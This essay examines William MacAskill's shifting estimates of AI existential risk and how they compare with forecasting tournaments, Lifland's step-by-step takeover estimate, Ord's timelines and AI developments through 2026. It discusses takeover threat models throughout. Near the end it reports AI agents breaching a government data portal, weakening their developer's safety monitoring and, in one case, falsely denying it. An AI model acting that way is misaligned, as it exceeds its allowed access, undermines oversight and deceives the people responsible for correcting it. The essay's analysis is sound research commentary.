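A commenter called ofer didn't think the change of method removed the danger. If deep learning produced a system extremely good at pursuing a given objective, the main arguments in Bostrom's book *Superintelligence* would still apply. If the system was powerful but pursued something else, the risk might be worse. MacAskill knew of a similar worry at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a research group Yudkowsky co-founded, that training an AI to maximise a reward might give it aims other than the reward. Evolution, for example, selected humans for having descendants, yet people don't try to have as many children as possible.

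Paul Christiano worried instead that many slightly misaligned AI systems would gradually gain power and steer society towards whatever is easy to measure. MacAskill accepted that these newer arguments might be good, but Christiano's case rested on a couple of blog posts, and MacAskill wanted a much fuller public case before changing his estimate by much. It also bothered him that the arguments had changed while the conclusion stayed the same. Wiblin found this less suspicious, since a technology as powerful as machine intelligence could go wrong in several ways and people might identify the right ones only gradually. MacAskill answered that a specific argument was still needed, because AI might be as important as electricity or steel, and steel is not an existential risk.

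MacAskill reasonably asked for a fuller case that AI was dangerous, but the weakness of the existing case was not evidence that AI was safe. To get below 1%, he still had to rely on his base rates and his confidence that developers would be cautious.

### The two parts of the estimate

Tobias Baumann pointed out that MacAskill's estimate of the total risk from transformative AI depended on both the chance that it arrives and the chance that it causes a catastrophe if it does. The total is the product of the two, so if the first is 10%, the second must be below 10% to keep the total below 1%. Over the next two days, Nonn, the commenter who thought AI's progress should raise the odds quickly, set out much the same options and found each of them somewhat implausible.

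MacAskill did not put a number on either probability in 2019. He doubted that transformative AI would arrive this century, and he thought that if it did, it very likely would not cause extinction. He did not consider either of these much more likely than the other. The chance of arrival and the chance of catastrophe given arrival can move in opposite directions. To use numbers that are not MacAskill's, a 10% chance of arrival and a 10% chance of catastrophe given arrival produce a 1% total risk, while near-certain arrival and a 5% chance of catastrophe produce a total risk of about 5%. Someone who moved from the first pair of estimates to the second would have halved their estimate of the risk given arrival, but their total estimate would have risen about fivefold.

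His 2022 book gives figures closer to his own estimate. The endnote with the 3% chance of AI takeover also gives a 30% chance of faster-than-exponential growth this century. In the Effective Altruism Forum post *My take on What We Owe the Future* (2022), the forecaster Eli Lifland (elifland) assumed that AI would cause almost all of that growth and added the 3% for takeover to get a 33% chance of transformative AI. Greg Colbourn, commenting on the review, divided 3% by 33% to get a 9% chance of takeover if transformative AI arrives. That conditional risk would be higher if something other than AI accounted for part of the 30%.

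There is no comparable pair of figures for 2025. MacAskill and Moorhouse considered an intelligence explosion more likely than not this century. If that means a chance of at least 50%, and the 1% to 10% risk estimate covers the same period, the risk given an intelligence explosion is between 1% and 20%. That range includes the 9% from 2022, so the figures don't show whether MacAskill had become more or less hopeful about alignment.

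### Lifland's case that 3% was too low

Lifland put the chance of misaligned AI takeover this century at 35%. His estimate relied most on a method from the philosopher Joseph Carlsmith's report *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?*, which breaks the catastrophe into six steps and estimates the probability of each, assuming the earlier ones have happened.

| Step | Lifland's estimate |
|---|---|
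| By 2100, people can affordably build AI that makes plans, understands the world strategically and outperforms humans at tasks that bring power | 80% |
| There are strong incentives to build and deploy it | 85% |
| Making it safe is much harder than making a dangerous version that looks attractive | 75% |
| Some deployed systems seek power and cause more than $1 trillion in damage | 90% |
| Together, such systems permanently disempower humanity | 80% |
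| This is an existential catastrophe | 95% |

Multiplying these gives about 35%. Lifland first published 40%, then corrected it after finding a multiplication error. On the third step, he compared controlling a much more capable agent to a child hiring an adult to run the child's company. He saw little hope in existing alignment methods and hoped mainly that less dangerous AI could help with the research. He thought serious failures were almost inevitable once companies had deployed misaligned systems, though an early disaster might prompt people to act before they lost control.

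The product is very sensitive to its inputs. Six steps at 84% each multiply to about 35%, while six at 56% multiply to about 3%, so moderate disagreement at every step could explain the whole gap between Lifland and MacAskill. Lifland said that further thought might put his estimate anywhere between 10% and 90%, but even 10% is more than three times MacAskill's figure.

He also cited other people's estimates. Carlsmith had raised his estimate of the chance of catastrophe by 2070 from 5% to more than 10%. Two reviewers of Carlsmith's report gave higher figures: Nate Soares of MIRI gave more than 77%, and the AI forecaster Daniel Kokotajlo gave 65%. Samotsvety, a forecasting group that includes Lifland, gave 25% for takeover by 2100.

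Baumann's method shows that Lifland and MacAskill disagreed more about how dangerous sufficiently capable AI would be than about timelines. Lifland put the chance that it would arrive at about 2.4 times MacAskill's implied 33%. He put the chance of catastrophe given its arrival at about 44%, nearly five times MacAskill's implied 9%.

Lifland also objected to the endnote's attribution of most of the risk to hot or cold wars between great powers. He thought this could be literally true if tension between the US and China counted as a cold war, but that it misled readers about how AI takeover would probably happen. Little of his own 35% depended on such a war.

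MacAskill replied that he was too overloaded to engage fully. He praised the review as constructive criticism but did not defend the 3%. In another comment that year, which Lifland quoted, he agreed that the large majority of existential risk came from AI, which he took to be the median view among people working on such risks. In January 2020 he had told Wiblin that AI no longer stood out.

### The "optimistic end" in 2025

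MacAskill told 80,000 Hours that he was "still on the more optimistic end" compared with people who were really worried about AI. His estimate of 1% to 10% was optimistic only by that group's standards. Later in 2025 he defended his criticism of *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, in which Yudkowsky and Soares argue that superhuman AI would almost certainly kill everyone. In a reply to Rob Bensinger of MIRI, MacAskill said he did not dispute that the risk was worryingly high. He gave 1% to 40% as an example of an AI takeover risk that was "high, but not extremely high", and argued for pursuing many safety measures at once, including ways to slow an intelligence explosion.

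He named Carl Shulman and Paul Christiano among those who shared this broad picture, though he was more optimistic than they were. He thought much of his difference with Shulman might be because he expected a milder acceleration from AI improving its own software.

In *Better Futures*, an essay series published in August, MacAskill (2025) used an illustrative chance of more than 80% that humanity survives the century. He counted humanity as surviving if it avoids a near-total loss of value, whether through extinction or through AI taking over and creating a future worth almost nothing. He used the number to compare preventing catastrophe with improving the futures in which humanity survives. If survival has an 80% chance but leads to a future only 10% as good as it could be, eliminating the risk of catastrophe adds 2% of the best possible value, while making the surviving futures as good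 as possible adds 72%.

MacAskill called these figures "close to my views", though the series does not argue for the survival estimate. In a comment under the name wdmacaskill, he said his estimate of existential risk was "a little lower" than 20%, but not ten times lower. Of his 2025 figures, this is the most comparable to his 2019 estimate because both cover all causes over this century, though the 2025 figure more clearly includes disasters that leave people alive. Taken at face value, it means his total had returned most of the way to the 20% he abandoned in 2019.

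That total is hard to reconcile with the 1% to 10% he gave for AI in March. If the total is about 15%, at least a third of the risk must come from causes outside the AI figure, although in 2022 he had attributed the large majority to AI. Human seizure of power might account for part of the difference, but *Better Futures* treats concentration of power mainly as a threat to the future's quality, not to survival.

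## What MacAskill says he got wrong, and how his forecasts compare with events

In the March 2025 interview with 80,000 Hours, Rob Wiblin asked MacAskill what he now thought of the hinge post. MacAskill talked mostly about method. He said that in 2019 he had taken the outside view and expected a century of steady technological progress to continue. Someone taking the inside view, he said, can sometimes see that such a trend has to break because a more basic trend is continuing. He gave the example of COVID-19 in early 2020, when anyone who took the exponential growth in infections seriously could work out that daily life was about to change, though nothing in recent history suggested it.

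Since writing the post, MacAskill had informally tracked which kind of reasoning led to better predictions. He thought the inside view had consistently been more accurate, at least as practised by certain people in his circles. They had been right about the pandemic, the timing of the vaccine, solar power and the scaling of AI, and some had earned far more than market returns by betting on their views.

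He also thought the evidence about AI had improved. By 2025 models were doing fairly well on benchmarks of machine-learning research, and he believed that AI able to automate AI research was in sight. In 2019 he had said that rapid growth would probably continue for the next few centuries. His argument that investment in AI can jump from a tiny share of the economy only once is also a reason to doubt that this century's growth will be matched in later ones.

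80,000 Hours headed this part of the transcript "wrong(ish)", which is fair, since MacAskill didn't give a new probability that we live at the hinge of history. He was blunter about an older misjudgement, saying he had "really been proved wrong" about the seminars for Bostrom's *Superintelligence*, which he attended in 2012 and 2013. He had found them frustrating because he thought such speculative work would have little effect.

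### How good his comparison was

MacAskill wished he had compared the two methods formally. That would have meant choosing the questions in advance, writing down what each method predicted and scoring every answer. Instead he named four successes after they had happened. The betting profits have the same weakness, because people hear more about the winners than about those who lost money on an equally clever argument.

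He also said he wrote the post in 2017, but it appeared in September 2019, seven months after OpenAI announced GPT-2, an early large language model. The mistake makes the evidence seem to have changed more since the post than it had.

A comment from the time gives the COVID example some support. In March 2020, Linch complained under MacAskill's 2019 answers that some superforecasters (people with a record of accurate predictions in forecasting contests) were treating China's low death toll as a sign that other countries could easily do as well. Linch wrote that regular forecasters had known for over a week that this comparison was flawed.

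Solar power is a more doubtful example because other green technologies progressed more slowly than forecasters predicted. In 2022 the Forecasting Research Institute, which studies how well people predict, ran a tournament for 169 superforecasters and experts. The institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong*, published in September 2025, covers the first 38 questions with known answers. Hydrogen made with renewable electricity cost $7.50 a kilogram in 2024, while the median superforecaster had predicted $4.50 and the median expert $3.50. Machines that capture carbon dioxide from the air removed 0.01 million tonnes that year, against forecasts of 0.32 million from superforecasters and 0.60 million from experts. The experts presumably knew more about the technology, but their forecasts were less accurate on both questions.

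Over all 38 questions the two groups were about equally accurate, and individual forecasters in both groups did no better than a simple rule that extended the current trend. This result doesn't clearly favour the outside view, because MacAskill's inside view of AI also extends trends, in computing power and algorithmic efficiency. His outside view extends the steady pace of technology as a whole. He needed a reason to trust one trend over the other, and a record of successes in unrelated fields is only a weak one.

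### The superforecasters

MacAskill had named a better test in 2019. A reader asked how his new views compared with experts', and he said he was far more optimistic than researchers at the Future of Humanity Institute, the Oxford institute Bostrom directed. He discounted their opinion because people already worried about such risks were more likely to work there. He expected a panel of superforecasters who had heard all the arguments to be closer to his view than to the institute's, and wrote that he would change his mind if he was wrong about that.

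The 2022 tournament came close to being that panel. Participants argued in teams for four months, with prizes for persuading others as well as for accuracy.

| Event, by 2100 | Median superforecaster | Median expert |
|---|---|---|
| AI kills more than 10% of humanity within five years | 2.13% | 12% |
| AI leaves fewer than 5,000 people alive | 0.38% | 3% |
| Human extinction from any cause | 1% | 6% |
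| World output grows by more than 15% in a year | 2.75% | 19% |

The AI risk figures come from Hadshar, who later worked with MacAskill on *Three Types of Intelligence Explosion*. The experts in those two rows are AI specialists. The total for extinction comes from the Forecasting Research Institute's *Announcing “Forecasting Existential Risks”*. The growth forecasts come from Hadshar's *What do XPT forecasts tell us about AI timelines?* (2023), and their expert figure covers specialists in every field.

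MacAskill did well on the test he had set himself. The superforecasters' 1% is close to his 2019 figure of less than 1%, and far below Toby Ord's total of about 16%. The comparison slightly favours him, because an AI takeover that left people alive would be an existential catastrophe but would not count as extinction. The superforecasters were more sceptical than he was about growth. They gave a less than 3% chance of even one year of growth above 15%, while in January 2020 he had put the chance of a new growth mode within a century at about 10%.

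So the result gave him no reason to raise his estimates. He raised them anyway, and told 80,000 Hours that superforecasters did not share many of his current views. This is consistent only if he trusted their judgement of AI less than he had in 2019.

Some evidence for doing so soon appeared. The tournament had included questions on scores on three AI benchmarks and on when AI would perform at gold-medal level in the International Mathematical Olympiad, which it did in July 2025. Superforecasters had given an average probability of 9.7% to the four outcomes that occurred, and experts had given 24.6%. For the Olympiad result, the figures were 2.3% and 8.6%. Both groups underestimated the pace of progress, superforecasters much more than experts. But all four outcomes depended on how fast language models improved, so they are closer to one observation than to four.

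This is a reason to discount the superforecasters on timelines but not on risk, because the Forecasting Research Institute found almost no correlation between accuracy on the settled questions and beliefs about long-term danger.

After the tournament, a survey asked participants to assume that AGI arrives by 2070. On that assumption, the superforecasters who answered put the chance of AI causing extinction by 2100 at 1%, up from 0.225% in the tournament. The AI experts went from 2% to 6%. Someone who accepted MacAskill's timelines and the superforecasters' view of the danger would therefore arrive at about 1%, the bottom of his 2025 range. This suggests that much of his disagreement with them is about when AGI will arrive.

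The experts are not a neutral standard either, because the selection effect MacAskill saw at the Future of Humanity Institute probably affected them too. About 42% of them had attended an effective altruism meetup, compared with 9% of the superforecasters. In *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk*, Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025) report that neither side materially changed the other's views through discussion, and suggest that participants looked for evidence confirming what they already believed.

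Estimates of small probabilities also depend on how the question is worded. In a related survey of the public, asking for odds instead of percentages lowered estimates of extinction risk by six orders of magnitude. One of the institute's employees thought the wording would have affected tournament participants less, since they had more practice with probabilities or had settled views. Still, the survey result is a reason not to make much of the difference between 0.4% and 1%.

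Superforecasters have since moved in MacAskill's direction. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) describes a survey from April and May 2026 that repeated a question asked nine months earlier about AI's impact by 2040. On a ten-point scale, superforecasters raised their average estimate by 0.39 points and experts raised theirs by 0.20.

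### Narrow tools, mathematics and growth

MacAskill's clearest error was his 2019 forecast that AI would stay narrow. By December 2026 the leading AI products were general-purpose models that write software, do research calculations and carry out freelance projects. He was more accurate in expecting gradual progress. The Bostrom–Yudkowsky scenario, in which a single program rewrites itself into superintelligence within days, has not happened, though AI has moved from one kind of task to the next much faster than he expected.

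His 2025 forecast about mathematics was right. Wiblin suggested that AI might soon bring rapid progress in pure mathematics while laboratory sciences lagged, and MacAskill agreed. Later in the interview he listed mathematics and computer science among the fields that could move fastest, because they need few physical experiments.

The progress came within two years. On September 8, 2026, OpenAI announced a solution to the Navier–Stokes problem, which concerns the equations of fluid flow, according to the theoretical computer science blog Computational Complexity (2026). The problem is one of the seven Millennium Prize Problems, each with a $1 million reward. On November 20, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof of another, the Riemann hypothesis, a conjecture about the distribution of prime numbers. He found it with the help of the company's Claude model, according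 to *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math’s most famous problem* (Williams, 2026). The proof is 17 million lines of code in Lean, a language that lets a computer check every step. *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (Lean and Mathlib communities, 2026) certified the proof the next day, after several independent checking programs had accepted it.

Experts had expected this to take longer. In a survey the year before, reported in *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025), the median expert gave a 60% chance that AI would solve or substantially help solve a Millennium Prize Problem by 2040.

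Some of this work needed more human help than the rest. *A claimed proof of the Riemann Hypothesis, checked in Lean* (Torres, 2026), citing *Quanta Magazine*, describes months of expert guidance from Alpöge. By contrast, most of the 377 results OpenAI released in October came from a single prompt each. MacAskill doubted whether mastering mathematics would change the wider world, and that question is still open.

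His 2019 forecast that growth would not take off has held so far. The International Monetary Fund's estimates of world growth in 2024 and 2025 are a little above 3%, whereas output that doubled every six months would grow by 300% a year. But the forecast covers a century, and only seven years have passed. Ordinary growth in 2026 also fits his 2025 view, in which growth accelerates after AI can do most research, so the growth figures are not yet evidence for one view over the other.

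### Human-level AI by 2028 or 2030

MacAskill's forecast of three to five years dates from March 2025, so it will not come due until some time between early 2028 and early 2030. Even then it would be hard to score, because he said only that he took the possibility "really quite seriously".

The strongest evidence in its favour is the Remote Labor Index, which gives AI agents real freelance projects and counts how often their work is at least as good as a professional's. When Mazeika and colleagues introduced it in October 2025, the best agent succeeded on 2.5% of projects. In November 2026 Anthropic reported 41.3% for its Claude Fable 5.2 model, an increase few people would have expected. The model still failed on more than half the projects, and a freelance project with a clear brief is easier to hand over to an AI than a post in an organisation.

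MacAskill's argument depends more on automated AI research, for which the evidence is weaker. In October 2026, nineteen months after he said such automation was in sight, the research group Epoch AI asked models to invent a training method as good as a recent human one they had not seen. After thousands of dollars' worth of experiments, OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol achieved 15% of the human method's gain and Claude Fable 5 achieved 2%. Two newer models did better but did not fully solve the task, even though they already knew of the human method.

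Google DeepMind has given two different accounts of AI's effect on its own work. In October 2026 it reported no significant acceleration, although AI wrote most of its production code. A person still had to steer or contribute to about 88% of code changes. In an interview published on November 29, Koray Kavukcuoglu, one of the lab's leaders, called AI's help in building its successors a major factor in recent gains. Both accounts could be true if ideas are getting harder to find and AI's help is keeping progress at its usual pace. The October account is stronger evidence because it rests on an internal index of capability, while Kavukcuoglu gave no comparable measurement.

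Forecasters mostly expect AGI well after 2030. In the spring 2026 survey, the median expert gave an 80% chance that most of the panel would agree before 2100 that AGI exists. If that happens, experts expect it around 2050 and superforecasters around 2047. On the same condition, experts gave a 25% chance of it happening by 2039, or about 20% overall. The survey's demanding definition requires AI to outperform nine out of ten professionals in every mainly non-physical occupation, on at least 90% of their economically useful non-physical tasks, for no more than five times the cost.

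The same panel may still be underestimating the pace. It predicted the length of software task, measured by the time an expert needs, that AI would be able to complete with 80% reliability by the end of 2026. Its median forecasts were between three and four hours. Before the survey closed in May, a preview of Anthropic's Mythos model had reached three hours and six minutes.

### Ord's case for broad timelines

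Toby Ord, who argued in 2019 that MacAskill's prior for the hinge was far too low, has become a leading critic of confidence in short timelines. In *Broad Timelines*, published in March 2026, he argued that people should spread their probability over a wide range of dates instead of choosing between short and long timelines. Well-informed experts disagree, and nobody has good grounds for assuming that the other side is simply mistaken. Many experts are also much less certain than their headline dates suggest. Daniel Kokotajlo, known for short timelines, considered 2028 the most likely year for AI that matches top human experts, but gave only a 27% chance that it would arrive by then and a 10% chance that it would take more than 25 years.

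Ord's own median is 2038, with an 80% interval from three years to a hundred. His forecast is for transformative AI, which he defines roughly as AI that could take over the world if it were misaligned and that doubles the rate of scientific and technological progress. A commenter on *Broad Timelines* objected that people could argue for years about whether AI had met such a definition. The arrival of AGI is also hard to date, and Ord thought it already debatable whether current models qualified. He mentioned a February article in *Nature* arguing that they did.

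In *Toby Ord on where AGI timelines go wrong*, recorded in July, Ord explained to Wiblin (2026) why he expected a longer wait for AGI. AI keeps mastering benchmarks, but nobody knows how many more abilities lie between the latest benchmark and AGI. Computing power for AI grew quickly partly because companies spent more and diverted existing chip production, and neither can go on indefinitely. The biggest recent gains were in mathematics and programming, where a model can attempt a problem repeatedly and learn from a reliable check of the answer. Running a café offers no such check, and a model learning by the same method might have to run 100,000 unprofitable cafés first.

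Ord also thinks AI improving AI probably won't cause an intelligence explosion. Research involves choosing problems and inventing new concepts as well as writing code, and progress might level off even if AI could do all of this work. This view contradicts MacAskill more directly than Ord's dates do, because MacAskill and Moorhouse consider an intelligence explosion this century more likely than not.

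The proofs of late 2026 fit Ord's account, because Lean provides the kind of check he described. The jump in the Remote Labor Index fits it less well, because nobody can automatically check a design or a video the way Lean checks a proof. On the other side of the debate, the *Q2.5 2026 timelines update* (2026), from the forecasters behind the AI Futures Model, gives slightly shorter timelines than before.

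Ord and MacAskill may disagree less about dates than their reputations suggest. Ord's interval leaves a 10% chance of transformative AI before about March 2029, and in July he couldn't rule it out within nine months. A person could take such a chance "really quite seriously". Ord advises preparing for early arrival without abandoning projects that take a decade. Giving What We Can, which he and MacAskill founded in 2009, took years to pass 10,000 members.

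### Safe by default

In 2019 MacAskill expected AI to be "safe by default". He reasoned from his example of an imaginary arms company that developers would not risk killing themselves and everyone else. No AI system has since come close to killing everyone, so he has been right so far in that narrow sense. The events of 2026 are more useful as evidence of how careful developers are.

By mid-October OpenAI had published 19 cases of its agents misbehaving. In June one agent breached an Australian government portal for Medicare data, and the government did not learn of it until September. In two other cases agents treated routine instructions as permission to weaken OpenAI's safety monitoring, and one then falsely denied it. OpenAI had no satisfying explanation, which makes it unlike the arms company MacAskill had in mind.

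But OpenAI also shelved the planned October release of GPT-6.1 Astra after the model fell short of the company's standards in alignment tests. In November, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, announced that it had delayed training its next model by at least six weeks to improve security and alignment. Both companies made a sacrifice for the sake of caution, as MacAskill predicted, but a modest one. OpenAI released a later model, GPT-6.2 Astra, in November, and forecasters at the AI Futures Project estimated that Anthropic's delay would postpone dangerous capabilities by two or three days. MacAskill's forecast is still open, because none of these models was powerful enough to test whether this much caution is sufficient.

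MacAskill's 2025 estimate of a 1% to 10% existential risk from AI is even harder to score. The chance of survival is 99% if the risk is 1% and 90% if the risk is 10%, so survival would favour the lower figure by a factor of only 1.1. It would favour a 10% estimate over a 50% estimate by a factor of only 1.8. A catastrophe would favour 10% over 1% by a factor of ten, but it wouldn't refute either figure, since unlikely things sometimes happen, and it might leave no one alive to assess the forecasts. AGI will arrive only once, so the estimate can't be checked against many cases, as weather forecasts can be by counting how often it rains on days given a 10% chance.
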